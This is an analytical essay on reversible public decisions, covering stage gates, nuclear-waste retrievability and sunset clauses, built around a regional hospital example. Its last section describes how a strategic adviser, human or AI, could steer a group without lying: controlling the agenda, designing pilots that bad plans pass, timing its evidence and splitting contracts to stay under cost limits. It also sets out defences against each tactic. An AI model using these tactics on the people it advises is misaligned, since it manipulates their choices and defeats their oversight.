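In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) wanted governments to try out reforms and keep or discard them according to the results. He saw that politicians who promise that a particular reform will work cannot risk an honest test of it. He proposed that they instead commit to addressing the problem and promise to try something else if the first attempt fails. A regional leader could follow this advice by promising to reduce deaths in emergency care and presenting the large hospital as the first method to test.

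### Why gates often stop nothing

A gate is the point between two steps of a staged project. A working gate needs a date, a list of results the project must have achieved by then, and someone with the power to stop the project. Whether stopping makes sense also depends on where the gate is. The table shows how large the hospital's benefit must be at each of four possible gates to justify continuing.

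| Already spent (million) | Still to pay (million) | Recoverable by stopping (million) | Benefit needed to go on (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| 150 | 350 | 40 | 390 |
| 300 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 450 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the true benefit is 350 million, the region should stop at either of the first two gates but go on at the last two. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this kind of process rational escalation. A late gate is still useful for stopping a terrible plan, but the region has most of its power to stop at the early gates, when it knows least.

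Even early gates can fail. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, point out that a project's flexibility comes from being able to abandon it, not from paying in instalments. The holder of a financial option can look up the share price, cannot influence it, and has to decide by a fixed date. A project team usually has no such price or date, and its own work affects the result.

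Failure is also impossible to prove. A company can show that a product succeeds by selling it, but after a disappointing trial, managers who want to continue can always argue that it might still succeed with more time, more money or different customers. If the hospital had few patients, its supporters could suggest making it a national cancer centre, although nobody mentioned cancer when the assembly approved the plan.

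Adner and Levinthal propose fixing the aims and the deadline at the start, though they admit that this has a drawback. Pfizer first developed sildenafil for angina, with disappointing results, and later sold it very profitably as Viagra. If the company had held strictly to its original aim, it might have ended the work. The region could limit such losses by stopping the hospital project at the gate and treating the cancer centre as a new proposal, which would have to compete with other uses of the money.

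Venture capital firms pay young companies in rounds so that they can withhold the next payment, and they lose their own and their clients' money if they continue too long. But Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, found that they avoid ending unsuccessful investments. The firms became less likely to stop as the rounds went on, even as expected returns fell. Partners did not want to admit defeat in front of their colleagues, and relations with other investors also made it harder to leave.

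People seem to find it easier to stop a failing project when they are more distant from it. *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* found that foreign investors were readier than domestic ones to end failing investments. Elected politicians have more local ties than investors do, and voters rarely reward them for stopping a project in time. A region that wants to be able to stop a project between stages could therefore ask outsiders to judge whether the project has met its criteria, and require the assembly to vote again before releasing more money.

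### How a small yes can lead to a larger one

Starting small may also make people more willing to continue. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked housewives in California to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to list all their household products. Of the women who received only this request, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 53 per cent of those who had answered a few questions about soap on the telephone three days earlier.

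In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Among people who had received no earlier request, 17 per cent agreed. Among those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76 per cent did. Even among those first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful, just under half agreed.

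These were small experiments, and later research found a much weaker effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the studies available in 1983 and found that nearly half showed no effect or the opposite one. James Dillard and colleagues found only a small average effect the following year. Jerry Burger suggested in a 1999 review that the method works best when people have actually carried out the first request and the second continues it.

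Both conditions apply to a staged public project, so an assembly that has approved the design may be slightly more inclined to approve the foundations. But none of these experiments involved politicians spending public money, and the falling cost of completion is probably a much stronger influence. A simple precaution against both is to show the assembly, before it votes on the first stage, the project's full cost and the point after which stopping will no longer make sense.

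### Radioactive waste

The most thorough attempt to keep a large decision open concerns the disposal of radioactive waste deep underground. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency distinguishes between reversing decisions and retrieving waste already in place. It also publishes a scale on which retrieval becomes harder and more expensive at each stage.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval involves |
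|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage, before disposal | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Repeating the placement in reverse |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Digging out the filled tunnels |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Digging new access from the surface |
| 6 | In the distant future, in decaying packages | Mining the waste |

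The scale is useful because a promise of retrievability means little unless it is tied to a specific stage. In 1999, a company began storing toxic industrial waste in a former potash mine in Alsace, on the understanding that the waste could be retrieved. A fire ended the operation in 2002, after the company had stored about 44,000 tonnes. The mine's walls were slowly closing in, which made removal more dangerous every year. Workers eventually retrieved some of the most toxic waste, and the state decided to leave the rest there permanently.

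The Asse salt mine in Germany was in effect a pilot that became full-scale disposal without anyone deciding that it should. Operators placed about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste there between 1967 and 1978, officially as research. Water has been seeping into the mine for decades. A 2013 law requires the drums to be retrieved, but retrieval has not begun.

France has tried to avoid both outcomes by law. Its planned repository, Cigéo, would hold the country's most dangerous radioactive waste in clay about 500 metres underground, near Bure in eastern France. The law requires the repository to remain reversible for at least a hundred years. It defines reversibility as later generations' ability either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Autorité environnementale's *Demande d'autorisation de création du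 centre de stockage de déchets radioactifs Cigéo* notes that construction is deliberately gradual so that changes remain possible.

Cigéo is to begin with a pilot phase. The waste must remain easy to recover throughout this phase, and Andra, the public agency responsible, must test removing packages. *Les revues de réversibilité* (2026), by ANCCLI, the association of France's local nuclear information committees, describes the steps after the pilot. Andra reports on the pilot, a scientific commission and the nuclear safety authority give their opinions, and a parliamentary office evaluates the report. The government must then present a bill adapting the conditions of reversibility, and full operation needs a separate authorisation from the safety authority. According to ANCCLI (2025), no other French nuclear installation has to return to Parliament in this way after its initial approval.

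The project passed several steps in the past year. An official of the safety authority told a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale that Andra's application was good enough for a public inquiry, but that Andra would have to supply more evidence later. The inquiry, which must take place before the government can authorise the project, ran from May to July 2026. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) reported in September that it had ended with a favourable opinion.

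La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo* reports 1,528 public contributions in favour of the project and 1,548 against. The commissioners approved it with two reservations. They want Parliament to receive reviews of reversibility every five years, and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 waste packages and a restricted underground area. They also recommend further work on long-term storage, which would give a later parliament somewhere to put the waste if it decided against disposal. The decree authorising construction is expected in 2027.

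On paper, Cigéo meets more of the conditions for a good pilot than any of the Chinese or English trials. Its pilot phase will use the same rock and equipment as the full repository. CNDP's *Rapport final concertation continue* (2026), a report on years of public consultation, includes a series of discussions on what should count as success in the pilot, long before it starts. The weakest point is that nobody has set aside money for bringing packages back up, so the generation that discovers a mistake will have to pay to correct it. Cigéo also holds no waste yet, so none of its later gates has been tested in practice.

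Germany offers better evidence that a gate can stop a project of this kind. It had spent well over a billion euros exploring a salt dome at Gorleben as a possible repository, despite decades of protest. In 2017 parliament set geological criteria and ordered a new search covering the whole country. Three years later the federal company running the search, whose staff had not chosen Gorleben, excluded the site because it did not meet the criteria.

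Waste can stay in surface storage for decades while a country decides, but most public projects have no such fallback. To have a similar fallback, the region would need to keep its three small hospitals fully staffed until the new hospital had treated patients for a year or two. It would have to pay for both systems during that time and persuade nurses to stay in jobs that would probably end soon.

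## Do sunset clauses bring about a real second decision?

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless the group votes to renew it, so the measure's supporters have to win a second time and inaction helps their opponents. Legislators have attached such clauses to surveillance powers, tax cuts, gun control and entire government agencies. Some renewals involved serious reconsideration, but many were routine, and several measures lapsed even though a majority had voted to keep them.

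### What changes when the default changes

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if nobody acts. Congress can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one, but passing any bill is hard, so the default matters a great deal. When some members of the first Congress said a customs law needed no end date because a later Congress could repeal it, Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single chamber could block the repeal.

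Suppose a law needs the consent of two chambers and a president, and that years later each of the three is equally likely to favour or oppose it, independently of the others. A permanent law is repealed only if all three oppose it, so it has a one in eight chance of ending. A law with a sunset clause expires unless all three favour it, so it has a seven in eight chance of ending, even though opinion is the same in both cases.

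The difference would be much smaller in the region with the hospital plan, where one assembly decides by simple majority. If 51 of 100 members still want the plan and all of them attend, it stays in force with or without a sunset clause. The clause would mainly make sure the assembly found time to reconsider the plan.

A sunset clause also affects the timing of fights over a law. Gersen expects a temporary law to be easier to pass, because opponents can save their effort for the expiry date. But if that date is ten years away, companies and campaigners will treat the law as permanent for most of that time.

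A review clause requires someone to examine a measure, but the measure stays in force unless someone acts to change it. American law, for example, has required the Federal Communications Commission to review its telecommunications rules every two years since 1998 and consider which to repeal or change. A review can therefore help people understand a mistake, but it does not help much if those with authority are unwilling to act. A late review also does little damage.

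### Would the second decision be better?

Gersen gives three reasons to expect a better decision the second time. Legislators will know more about the measure's effects. Fear after an event such as a terrorist attack will have had time to fade. Lobbyists may be more honest if they know they will need the same legislators again in a few years.

The second reason applies well to AI advice, because the effect of that advice on opinions also fades. If the hospital plan expired a year after the referendum unless voters confirmed it, most of the effect of the first conversations would be gone by the second vote. The region would have to hold back the main building contracts until then, or the money already spent would give voters a new reason to continue. Voters might also consult the same adviser again just before voting.

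Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that sunset clauses produce much deliberation. She argues that Congress can correct a permanent law whenever it learns something new, and cites the ban on HIV-positive foreigners entering the United States, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed from the statute in 2008. The example is weaker than she suggests, because the correction took 15 years. Kysar also argues that repeated contact with lobbyists can make legislators dependent on them instead of making the lobbyists honest.

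Legislators do not always use better information when they decide whether to renew a law. Congress kept renewing a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes that Congress neither renews temporary laws automatically nor reliably learns from them.

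An end date can also distort the evidence. Companies may rush to use a temporary tax break, which makes it look more effective than a permanent one would be. They may also put off expensive changes required by a temporary rule until it expires, which makes the rule seem to have failed. Legislators could then misjudge which measures to extend and which to drop. In the hospital example, a five-year clause might discourage experienced nurses from moving to the new building, and the building's poor early results would be partly due to the clause.

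### Repeated expiry and lobbying

American tax law contains dozens of temporary tax breaks, called extenders, that Congress usually renews together. The tax credit for research and development began in 1981, and Congress renewed it many times, often for a year at a time, before making it permanent in 2015. Kysar reports that 11 of the 41 extenders due to end in 2007 either expired or became permanent. Only five of the 21 due to end in 2008 expired.

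She thinks this arrangement suits both legislators and lobbyists. When asked why the extenders were not permanent, a member of Congress replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" One lobbyist described promising clients a fight for a permanent tax break, securing a one-year extension and being hired again the next year.

Kysar argues that legislators can raise more from a series of short laws than from one lasting law because American law limits how much a donor can give a legislator at one time. Without such limits, the total might not rise, since an interest group should pay less for a shorter law. Suppose a group would give $50,000 for a ten-year tax break but can give only $10,000 in each two-year election period. If the tax break has no end date, the legislator can collect $10,000 for passing it. Five consecutive two-year tax breaks could bring in the full $50,000. This explains why legislators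 might prefer short laws, but Kysar's evidence that they do so for this reason is mostly anecdotal.

The hospital plan would be less open to this problem if its clause required one more vote instead of a vote every year. But repeated votes can be useful for a surveillance power, because the power can change as technology changes and its opponents may have few other chances to make the government defend it.

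### How an end date can hide the cost

Congress normally counts the cost of a tax cut over a fixed period, often ten years. Suppose a cut would cost $50 billion a year and Congress has set a ten-year limit of $350 billion. The cut's supporters can reduce it to $35 billion a year, or keep the full amount and end it after seven years. They will probably choose the early end date if they expect a later Congress to renew the cut.

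In 2001, Congress put an end date on an entire tax law. Orszag and Gale (2003), in *Sunsets in the Tax Code*, described this as a dramatic departure from the minor provisions that had carried end dates before. In 2003, centrist legislators insisted on a limit of $350 billion, and Republican leaders used end dates to fit larger tax cuts within it. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argued that such laws were really permanent laws designed to get around budget limits. Later events largely supported this view, since Congress extended the cuts in 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013.

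Yin (2009), in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, argues instead that permanent laws leave more of their cost uncounted than temporary ones. When Congress passes a permanent tax cut, it counts the cost of the first ten years and may never count the rest. If the cut expires, Congress has to count the cost of the next period before renewing it.

Yin's argument is sound if Congress follows its own accounting rules, but Kysar warned in 2011 that Congress could change the baseline for measuring costs. The Senate did so in 2025. The 2017 tax cuts for individuals were due to end that December, and extending them would cost about $3.8 trillion over ten years by the usual method. Senate Republicans measured the cost as if the cuts were already permanent, so extending them appeared almost free. In 2017, Congress had counted the savings from the end date,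 but it then largely ignored the cost of removing it. Kysar's *Tax Law and the Eroding Budget Process* had already used the many end dates in the 2017 law as an example of budget rules distorting tax policy.

An AI adviser that presents a temporary measure should give two costs, one if the measure ends on time and one if the group renews it. For a seven-year tax cut of $50 billion a year, the ten-year costs would be $350 billion and $500 billion.

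### Renewals and lapses

The table shows what happened to seven well-known American measures when their end dates arrived.

| Measure | End date | Outcome | Main votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault-weapons ban of 1994 | September 2004 | Lapsed | Senate 52–47 for renewal, but the bill containing it failed |
| PATRIOT Act surveillance powers | End of 2005 | Most became permanent in March 2006 after short extensions | Senate 89–10, House 280–138 |
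| Tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 | End of 2010 | Extended for two years, then mostly permanent | 2010: Senate 81–19, House 277–148 |
| Last temporary PATRIOT Act powers | March 2020 | Lapsed | House 278–136 and Senate 80–16, on different versions |
| Tax cuts of 2017 for individuals | End of 2025 | Mostly permanent from July 2025 | Senate 51–50, House 218–214 |
| Enhanced health-insurance subsidies | End of 2025 | Lapsed | Senate 51–48 for extension, with 60 needed |
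| Section 702 surveillance | June 2026 | Lapsed | House 198–218 on a short extension |

In three of the four lapses, a majority in at least one chamber had voted for renewal. A measure may therefore lapse because somebody blocked the vote or because two majorities wanted different versions, even if the legislature did not think the measure was a mistake. The Senate attached renewal of the weapons ban to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits, then rejected the whole bill by 90 to 8. In 2020 President Trump threatened to veto the surveillance bill, and House leaders withdrew it.

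The clearest second decisions came when Congress renewed a power with changes. The National Security Agency had used a section of the PATRIOT Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, a practice Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The section expired on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it the next day but ended the bulk collection. Without the end date, supporters of the programme could have kept it by blocking any new law.

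End dates can also make it easier to pass a law that then becomes permanent. Reason's *Don't Let the Sun Go Down on Me*, a note on an article by Chris Mooney, argues that a sunset clause reassures sceptics and that legislators can quietly remove it later. The original PATRIOT Act partly fits this description. Congress made 14 of its 16 temporary provisions permanent in 2006, but only after an intense debate.

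### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also collected messages from Americans in contact with those foreigners. Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal put new limits on the FBI's searches for Americans' messages. A proposal to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House in a 212–212 tie.

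The next deadline came in April 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that House leaders proposed a five-year renewal and then an 18-month one in a single night. Both failed, and shortly after 2 a.m. the House agreed to extend the powers by about ten days. Congress later moved the deadline to June. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that seven Republicans then joined Democrats in the Senate to defeat another attempt to extend the program.

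The final dispute was mainly about a nomination, not surveillance law. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that Congress was close to a three-year renewal until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, to oversee the intelligence agencies. Democrats feared that Pulte would misuse the information and refused to support an extension. The last House vote came on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day.

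Surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Once those orders expire, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target. This transition rule avoided a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also gave members of Congress who were holding out for something else less reason to avoid a lapse.

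The deadline also did not give Congress and the public all the relevant information. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the March ruling criticised search filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the safeguards required since 2024. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but had published neither by late October. By then, Trump was demanding that Congress pass his elections bill along with any renewal.

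In November, some senior Democrats urged Republicans to renew the surveillance power before the new Congress arrived in January. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* reports that more than two dozen campaign groups asked leaders not to put the renewal into the annual defence bill or any other bill that Congress has to pass. If it were in the defence bill, members could not reject the power without also rejecting the defence budget, so it would be hard to tell from the vote whether they wanted the power.

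### Why some measures lapsed

The 2017 tax cuts and the enhanced health-insurance subsidies were both due to expire at the end of 2025. Republicans had passed the tax cuts without any Democratic votes, while Democrats had created the subsidies in 2021 and extended them in 2022 without any Republican votes. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress when the measures came up for renewal, and they kept their own tax cuts and let the Democrats' subsidies lapse.

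Senate procedure increased that advantage. Republicans extended the tax cuts through reconciliation, a budget process that stops opponents from blocking a bill with unlimited debate. They won 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie. Extending the subsidies had 51 votes to 48 but needed 60.

The enhanced subsidies lapsed despite having organised beneficiaries. More than 20 million people received them, insurers and hospitals lobbied for them, and Democrats accepted a 43-day government shutdown while demanding an extension. By contrast, any benefit from the weapons ban was spread thinly across the public, while gun owners who opposed it had an experienced lobby.

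How much people have invested in a law probably matters too, but these cases do not isolate its effect. Few people had built anything that depended on the weapons ban. The intelligence agencies had relied on Section 702 for 18 years, yet it lapsed, partly because its existing orders continued. Party control does not explain that lapse either, since the president's party controlled Congress and the opponents came from both parties.

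*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues more generally that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return after expiry. This fits the tax cuts well. If they had ended, most taxpayers would have faced an increase, which few legislators of either party wanted. A legislator who could accept the older rules on guns or insurance had much less reason to compromise.

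A lapse can become hard to reverse. The House passed a new assault-weapons ban in 2022 by 217 to 213, but the Senate did not vote on it. By then Americans had bought millions of the rifles that the expired ban had covered, and their owners had a reason to oppose a new ban. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can also influence behaviour after they end, even where that behaviour never depended on enforcement.

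### Ending agencies and whole bodies of law

American states have tried automatic expiry on a larger scale. By the early 1980s, 35 states had passed laws requiring periodic reviews of agencies or other public bodies, and most later abandoned these broad schemes. Kysar cites a report that Colorado's reviews cost $212,000 and saved $6,810 by ending three small agencies. Those figures don't include any improvements to the agencies that survived.

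Texas has had a sunset system since 1977. About 130 agencies have an end date, usually every twelve years, and a commission reviews each one before the legislature votes. The state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred the work of about 50 others. Most agencies it reviewed continued, often with changes. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds that agency reviews are associated with gains in some states, if the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is not automatic.

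But a credible threat of expiry can be misused as leverage on unrelated issues. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state medical board, which licenses doctors. The lieutenant governor had held back the renewal bill to force a special session on other subjects, including a proposed law on which toilets transgender people could use. Nobody had seriously suggested that Texas stop licensing doctors, and the special session renewed the board.

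Britain planned a much larger expiry after leaving the European Union. Under a bill introduced in September 2022, most of the EU laws that Britain had kept would have expired at the end of 2023 unless ministers acted to save them. The government did not know how many laws this covered, and its published count rose from about 2,400 to about 4,800. In May 2023 Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, dropped the plan and listed about 600 laws for repeal instead. She explained that officials had been concentrating on which laws to preserve rather than on reform.

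Departments had about a year to examine thousands of laws. Any important safety rule they overlooked would lapse, while saving a useless one would change little, so saving almost everything was the safest choice.

### When expiry would do harm

Suppose the hospital plan had included a clause ending the large hospital's funding after ten years unless the assembly renewed it. By then the small hospitals would be gone. A vote against renewal would leave the region without a hospital, so even members who thought the plan had been a mistake would vote to renew. The vote would probably be unanimous, and it would not show whether the plan had worked.

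The clause would be more useful if it applied to the power to close the small hospitals. The assembly could allow one closure at the start and let its permission for the other two expire unless members voted to renew it after the new hospital had treated patients for a year. The region would have to keep those two hospitals in working order until the vote. If the permission lapsed, they would stay open. That would be expensive, but members could vote against renewal without endangering anyone.

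Some measures work only if people expect them to last. Kysar gives the example of Social Security, which could not provide for retirement if workers thought it might end in ten years. Hospital staff also need some assurance before they move house. But a firmer promise that the hospital will stay will lead people to rely on it more, which will make the decision harder to reverse. The region could reduce this conflict by guaranteeing nurses a job somewhere in its health service instead of guaranteeing that one hospital will stay open.

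Once the old hospitals have closed, the assembly would do better with a review clause that requires a vote than with a sunset clause. The large hospital would keep its funding while an independent auditor prepared at least one costed alternative, such as opening two clinics in the valleys. Members would then have to choose between keeping the current arrangement and making a specific change. If they failed to agree, the hospital would continue to treat patients.

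## What happens when the adviser foresees the safeguards?

Option reasoning, pilots, staged commitments and sunset clauses work best when the adviser has no stake in the result. A strategic adviser, human or AI, wants a particular outcome and plans for the safeguards that could prevent it. It may influence which options the group compares, how a trial works and when the group votes, all without saying anything false. A group can defend itself better if it knows which part of each safeguard the adviser can influence.

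### How good steps can lead to a bad result

If every member of a group correctly judges each step in a series to be better for them than staying put, and nobody's preferences change along the way, nobody can end up worse off than at the start. Let u0 be how good a member considers her situation at the start, u1 how good she considers it after the first step, and so on up to un. If each value is greater than the one before, un must be greater than u0.

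A bad result therefore requires at least one of three things. People may have misjudged the effects of a step, as when an assembly approves a hospital on a cost estimate that turns out too low. Their preferences may have changed, so that they accept later steps they would once have refused. Or the steps may have harmed people whom nobody considered, such as patients from a neighbouring region who used the small hospitals. A group that suspects its adviser of leading it to a bad result can check for each of these.

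The argument compares the end only with the start, not with the other outcomes the group could have had. A resident whose situation improves from 50 to 56 in three steps might have reached 80 by a route that the first step closed, leaving her locked in. An honest adviser who always recommends the best next step can produce this result.

The argument also assumes that someone who prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man whose preferences don't follow this pattern. He wears a device with 1,001 settings that passes electric current through his body. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move down again. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every week he has a reason to advance. If he always does, he ends up with $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly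 give the money back to return to zero.

This can be seen as a case of misjudged effects. The last setting is agonising and the first is painless, so some of the steps between them must have made him worse off, even if he could not tell which. Either way, he would do better to compare each setting with zero as well as with the previous one. A health service that closes one of its 300 beds each month will have lost 60 after five years, though perhaps no single closure made a noticeable difference. Its managers could decide at the start how many closures to accept in total.

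The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes other ways a series of reasonable choices can lead to a bad result. One is that people give extra weight to whatever is close. Suppose they count an immediate benefit at full value and any later one at half. A benefit of 60 next year and one of 100 the year after then feel like 30 and 50, so they plan to wait for the larger one. When next year comes, the two feel like 60 and 50, and they take the smaller one. An adviser who can choose the date of a vote may therefore change its result without changing the facts.

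People may also be unable to rank two very different goods. The encyclopedia's example is Abraham, who could reasonably set out to obey God by sacrificing his son, or turn back at the foot of the mountain. But by then he would have damaged the boy's trust, so turning back would be worse than never having set out. A region that cannot weigh shorter journeys against better surgery could likewise end up worse off if it started the hospital plan, ran down the old hospitals and then changed its mind.

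### Steering a group through its agenda

Someone with circular preferences can lose out to whoever controls the order of his choices. If he prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A, he might pay a dollar for each of three trades and finish with the computer he started with. A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members does, because a different majority can form at each vote.

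In the 1970s, Charles Plott and Michael Levine used the agenda to influence their flying club's choice of a new fleet of aircraft. The club was going to choose by majority vote at a single meeting. Discussion had cut the possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions. Plott and Levine put the questions in an order meant to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, although they did not know how widely this holds.

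*Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) points out that groups often narrow a large number of options before they vote, through committee reports, a chairman or common consent. A group with an AI adviser may well leave this to the adviser.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* that foresight often does not help members resist if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. The table restates their example using the hospital plan, with three parties of equal size. The adviser sets the agenda and prefers, in order, the large hospital, Plan B, Plan A and the small hospitals.

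| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Small hospitals | Large hospital | Plan B | Plan A |
| Coast | Plan B | Plan A | Small hospitals | Large hospital |
| Valleys | Plan A | Small hospitals | Large hospital | Plan B |

All three parties would rather keep the small hospitals than build the large one. But two of the three prefer Plan A to the small hospitals, two prefer Plan B to Plan A, and two prefer the large hospital to Plan B. If the adviser proposes the plans in that order and the parties vote without thinking ahead, the region ends up with the large hospital. Each step harms only one party, a different one each time.

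If the parties do think ahead, they can work out that accepting Plan A in the first round will lead to the large hospital. Rejecting it would leave two more rounds, in which the adviser could still get Plan B passed. The city and the valleys prefer the large hospital to Plan B, so they vote for Plan A, and the result is the same.

Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, whoever sets the agenda always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition usually holds when a decision has three or more separate aspects, or when she can add money for particular groups. Her power is weaker if a member has a veto or if the group can reopen the question indefinitely, and stronger if there is a deadline, so she has a reason to invent one.

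The region could protect itself by requiring the last vote to be between the surviving plan and the present arrangement. The large hospital would then lose unanimously, and the adviser could achieve at most Plan A, the only option that a majority prefers to the small hospitals. Members should also be able to propose options that the adviser left out.

### Advice from someone who wants a particular answer

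An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor, who wants as many convictions as possible, may choose how to investigate but must report everything he finds.

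A perfect investigation of 100 defendants would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60. The prosecutor has told no lies, and the judge knows exactly how and why he designed the investigation. Yet it does not help her, because she is right about 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

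When the investigation points to innocence, however, the judge can be certain that the defendant is innocent, because no guilty defendant gets that result. A group can therefore put more trust in a biased adviser's evidence when that evidence goes against what the adviser wants.

The same numbers apply to a pilot. Suppose new population figures leave only a 30 per cent chance that the hospital will be worth 800 million, and otherwise it will be worth 200 million. Building it costs 500 million, so the region will either gain or lose 300 million, and should build only if success is at least as likely as failure. An adviser who favours building can design a pilot that every good plan passes, along with three in seven bad ones. The pilot then succeeds 60 per cent of the time, but half the plans that pass are bad, so the region's expected gain is zero.

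The region can do better by committing beforehand to build only if a successful pilot leaves it 90 per cent sure that the plan is good. The adviser then has to offer a pilot that few bad plans pass, and the region's expected gain rises to 80 million, compared with 90 million with perfect information. But the assembly has to keep to its standard. Building would still look worthwhile after a pilot that left the assembly 60 per cent sure, and an adviser who expected it to give in would have no reason to design a stricter pilot.

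### Advice about when to act

Timing raises a different problem, because a group can act later than it is advised to, but not earlier. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) examines how this affects advice that the decision-maker cannot check. Suppose only the adviser knows the best year to build the hospital, and he prefers to build one year after that. When he recommends building, the region realises that the best year has passed. It cannot go back, so building now is the best choice left. Because the region will follow his recommendation, the adviser has no reason to mislead it further, and the hospital is built only one year late.

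Now suppose the adviser prefers to build two years too early. When he recommends building, the region can work out that it should wait two years. He knows this, so he has a reason to make the best year seem closer than it is, and the region has a reason to discount what he says. Some information still gets through, but the advice is too vague to identify that year. Bias towards acting early is therefore harder to correct than bias towards delay.

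In the model, the best rule for an overeager adviser is to set an earliest date and follow the adviser's timing after that, and the group must commit to this rule in advance. Grenadier and colleagues also find that if the adviser's bias is small enough, handing over the decision is better than keeping it and listening to the adviser. This is a weak argument for letting an AI adviser decide, because a region would seldom know how large the bias was.

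The result changes when the group can verify the evidence. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) finds that an adviser who wants early action may then disclose everything immediately, because if he held something back, the group would expect to see it soon and wait for it. This holds only if he cannot promise to stay silent. If he could, he might release one imprecise result that made immediate action as likely as possible, and then say nothing more. An assembly should therefore keep the right to ask for further evidence, and be wary of an adviser who calls a report final and urges an immediate vote.

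An adviser who wants delay may stay quiet until the group is about to act and then release just enough information to make it wait. If his interests conflict strongly with the group's, the group gains nothing from this information. Orlov and colleagues apply their model to a drug company that wants to avoid a recall and runs tests unlikely to detect harm.

An adviser who wants the large hospital will want the region to build it early and abandon it late, if ever. After it opens, he could answer each serious proposal for reversal with another reassuring study, while the old buildings decay and their staff find other jobs. The assembly could limit this by deciding before the opening what evidence it will need to judge whether to reverse the decision, and by what date.

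### What foresight does to each safeguard

The table compares the four safeguards when the adviser is strategic.

| Safeguard | What it assumes about the adviser | How foresight weakens it | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option reasoning | It estimates the reversal cost honestly | It makes leaving look cheap or waiting look expensive | A builder's binding cancellation price |
| Pilot | It has no preferred result | It favours a trial that bad plans can pass | An independent designer and a standard set beforehand |
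| Staged commitment | It does not choose the order of the stages | It puts the steps that are hardest to undo first | Putting those steps last |
| Sunset clause | It will not shape the conditions of the second vote | It encourages people to depend on the measure before then | A working alternative when the vote takes place |

In the earlier calculation, the region should build at once only if stopping would cost it no more than 30 million. An adviser could make the plan appear to pass that test without giving a false figure. Suppose it recommends ten contracts that would each cost 5 million to cancel. Each is well within the limit, but together they exceed it by 20 million. The region needs a running total of cancellation costs, and it can test the adviser's estimate by asking builders to put the cancellation price in writing. If no builder will agree to the adviser's figure, that figure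 is probably too low.

When a group runs a pilot, it has to take several choices away from the adviser. It could draw the trial sites by lot and have someone else decide what to measure. It should also decide in advance what it will do if the pilot fails, because an adviser who foresees failure can prepare reasons to extend the trial.

When a decision is split into stages, their order can matter more than their number. Suppose the assembly votes separately on building the large hospital and closing the small ones. If it votes on the closures first, perhaps to free staff for the new building, the region will already need the large hospital by the second vote, so members will have no real choice. If it votes on building first, members can still refuse the closures.

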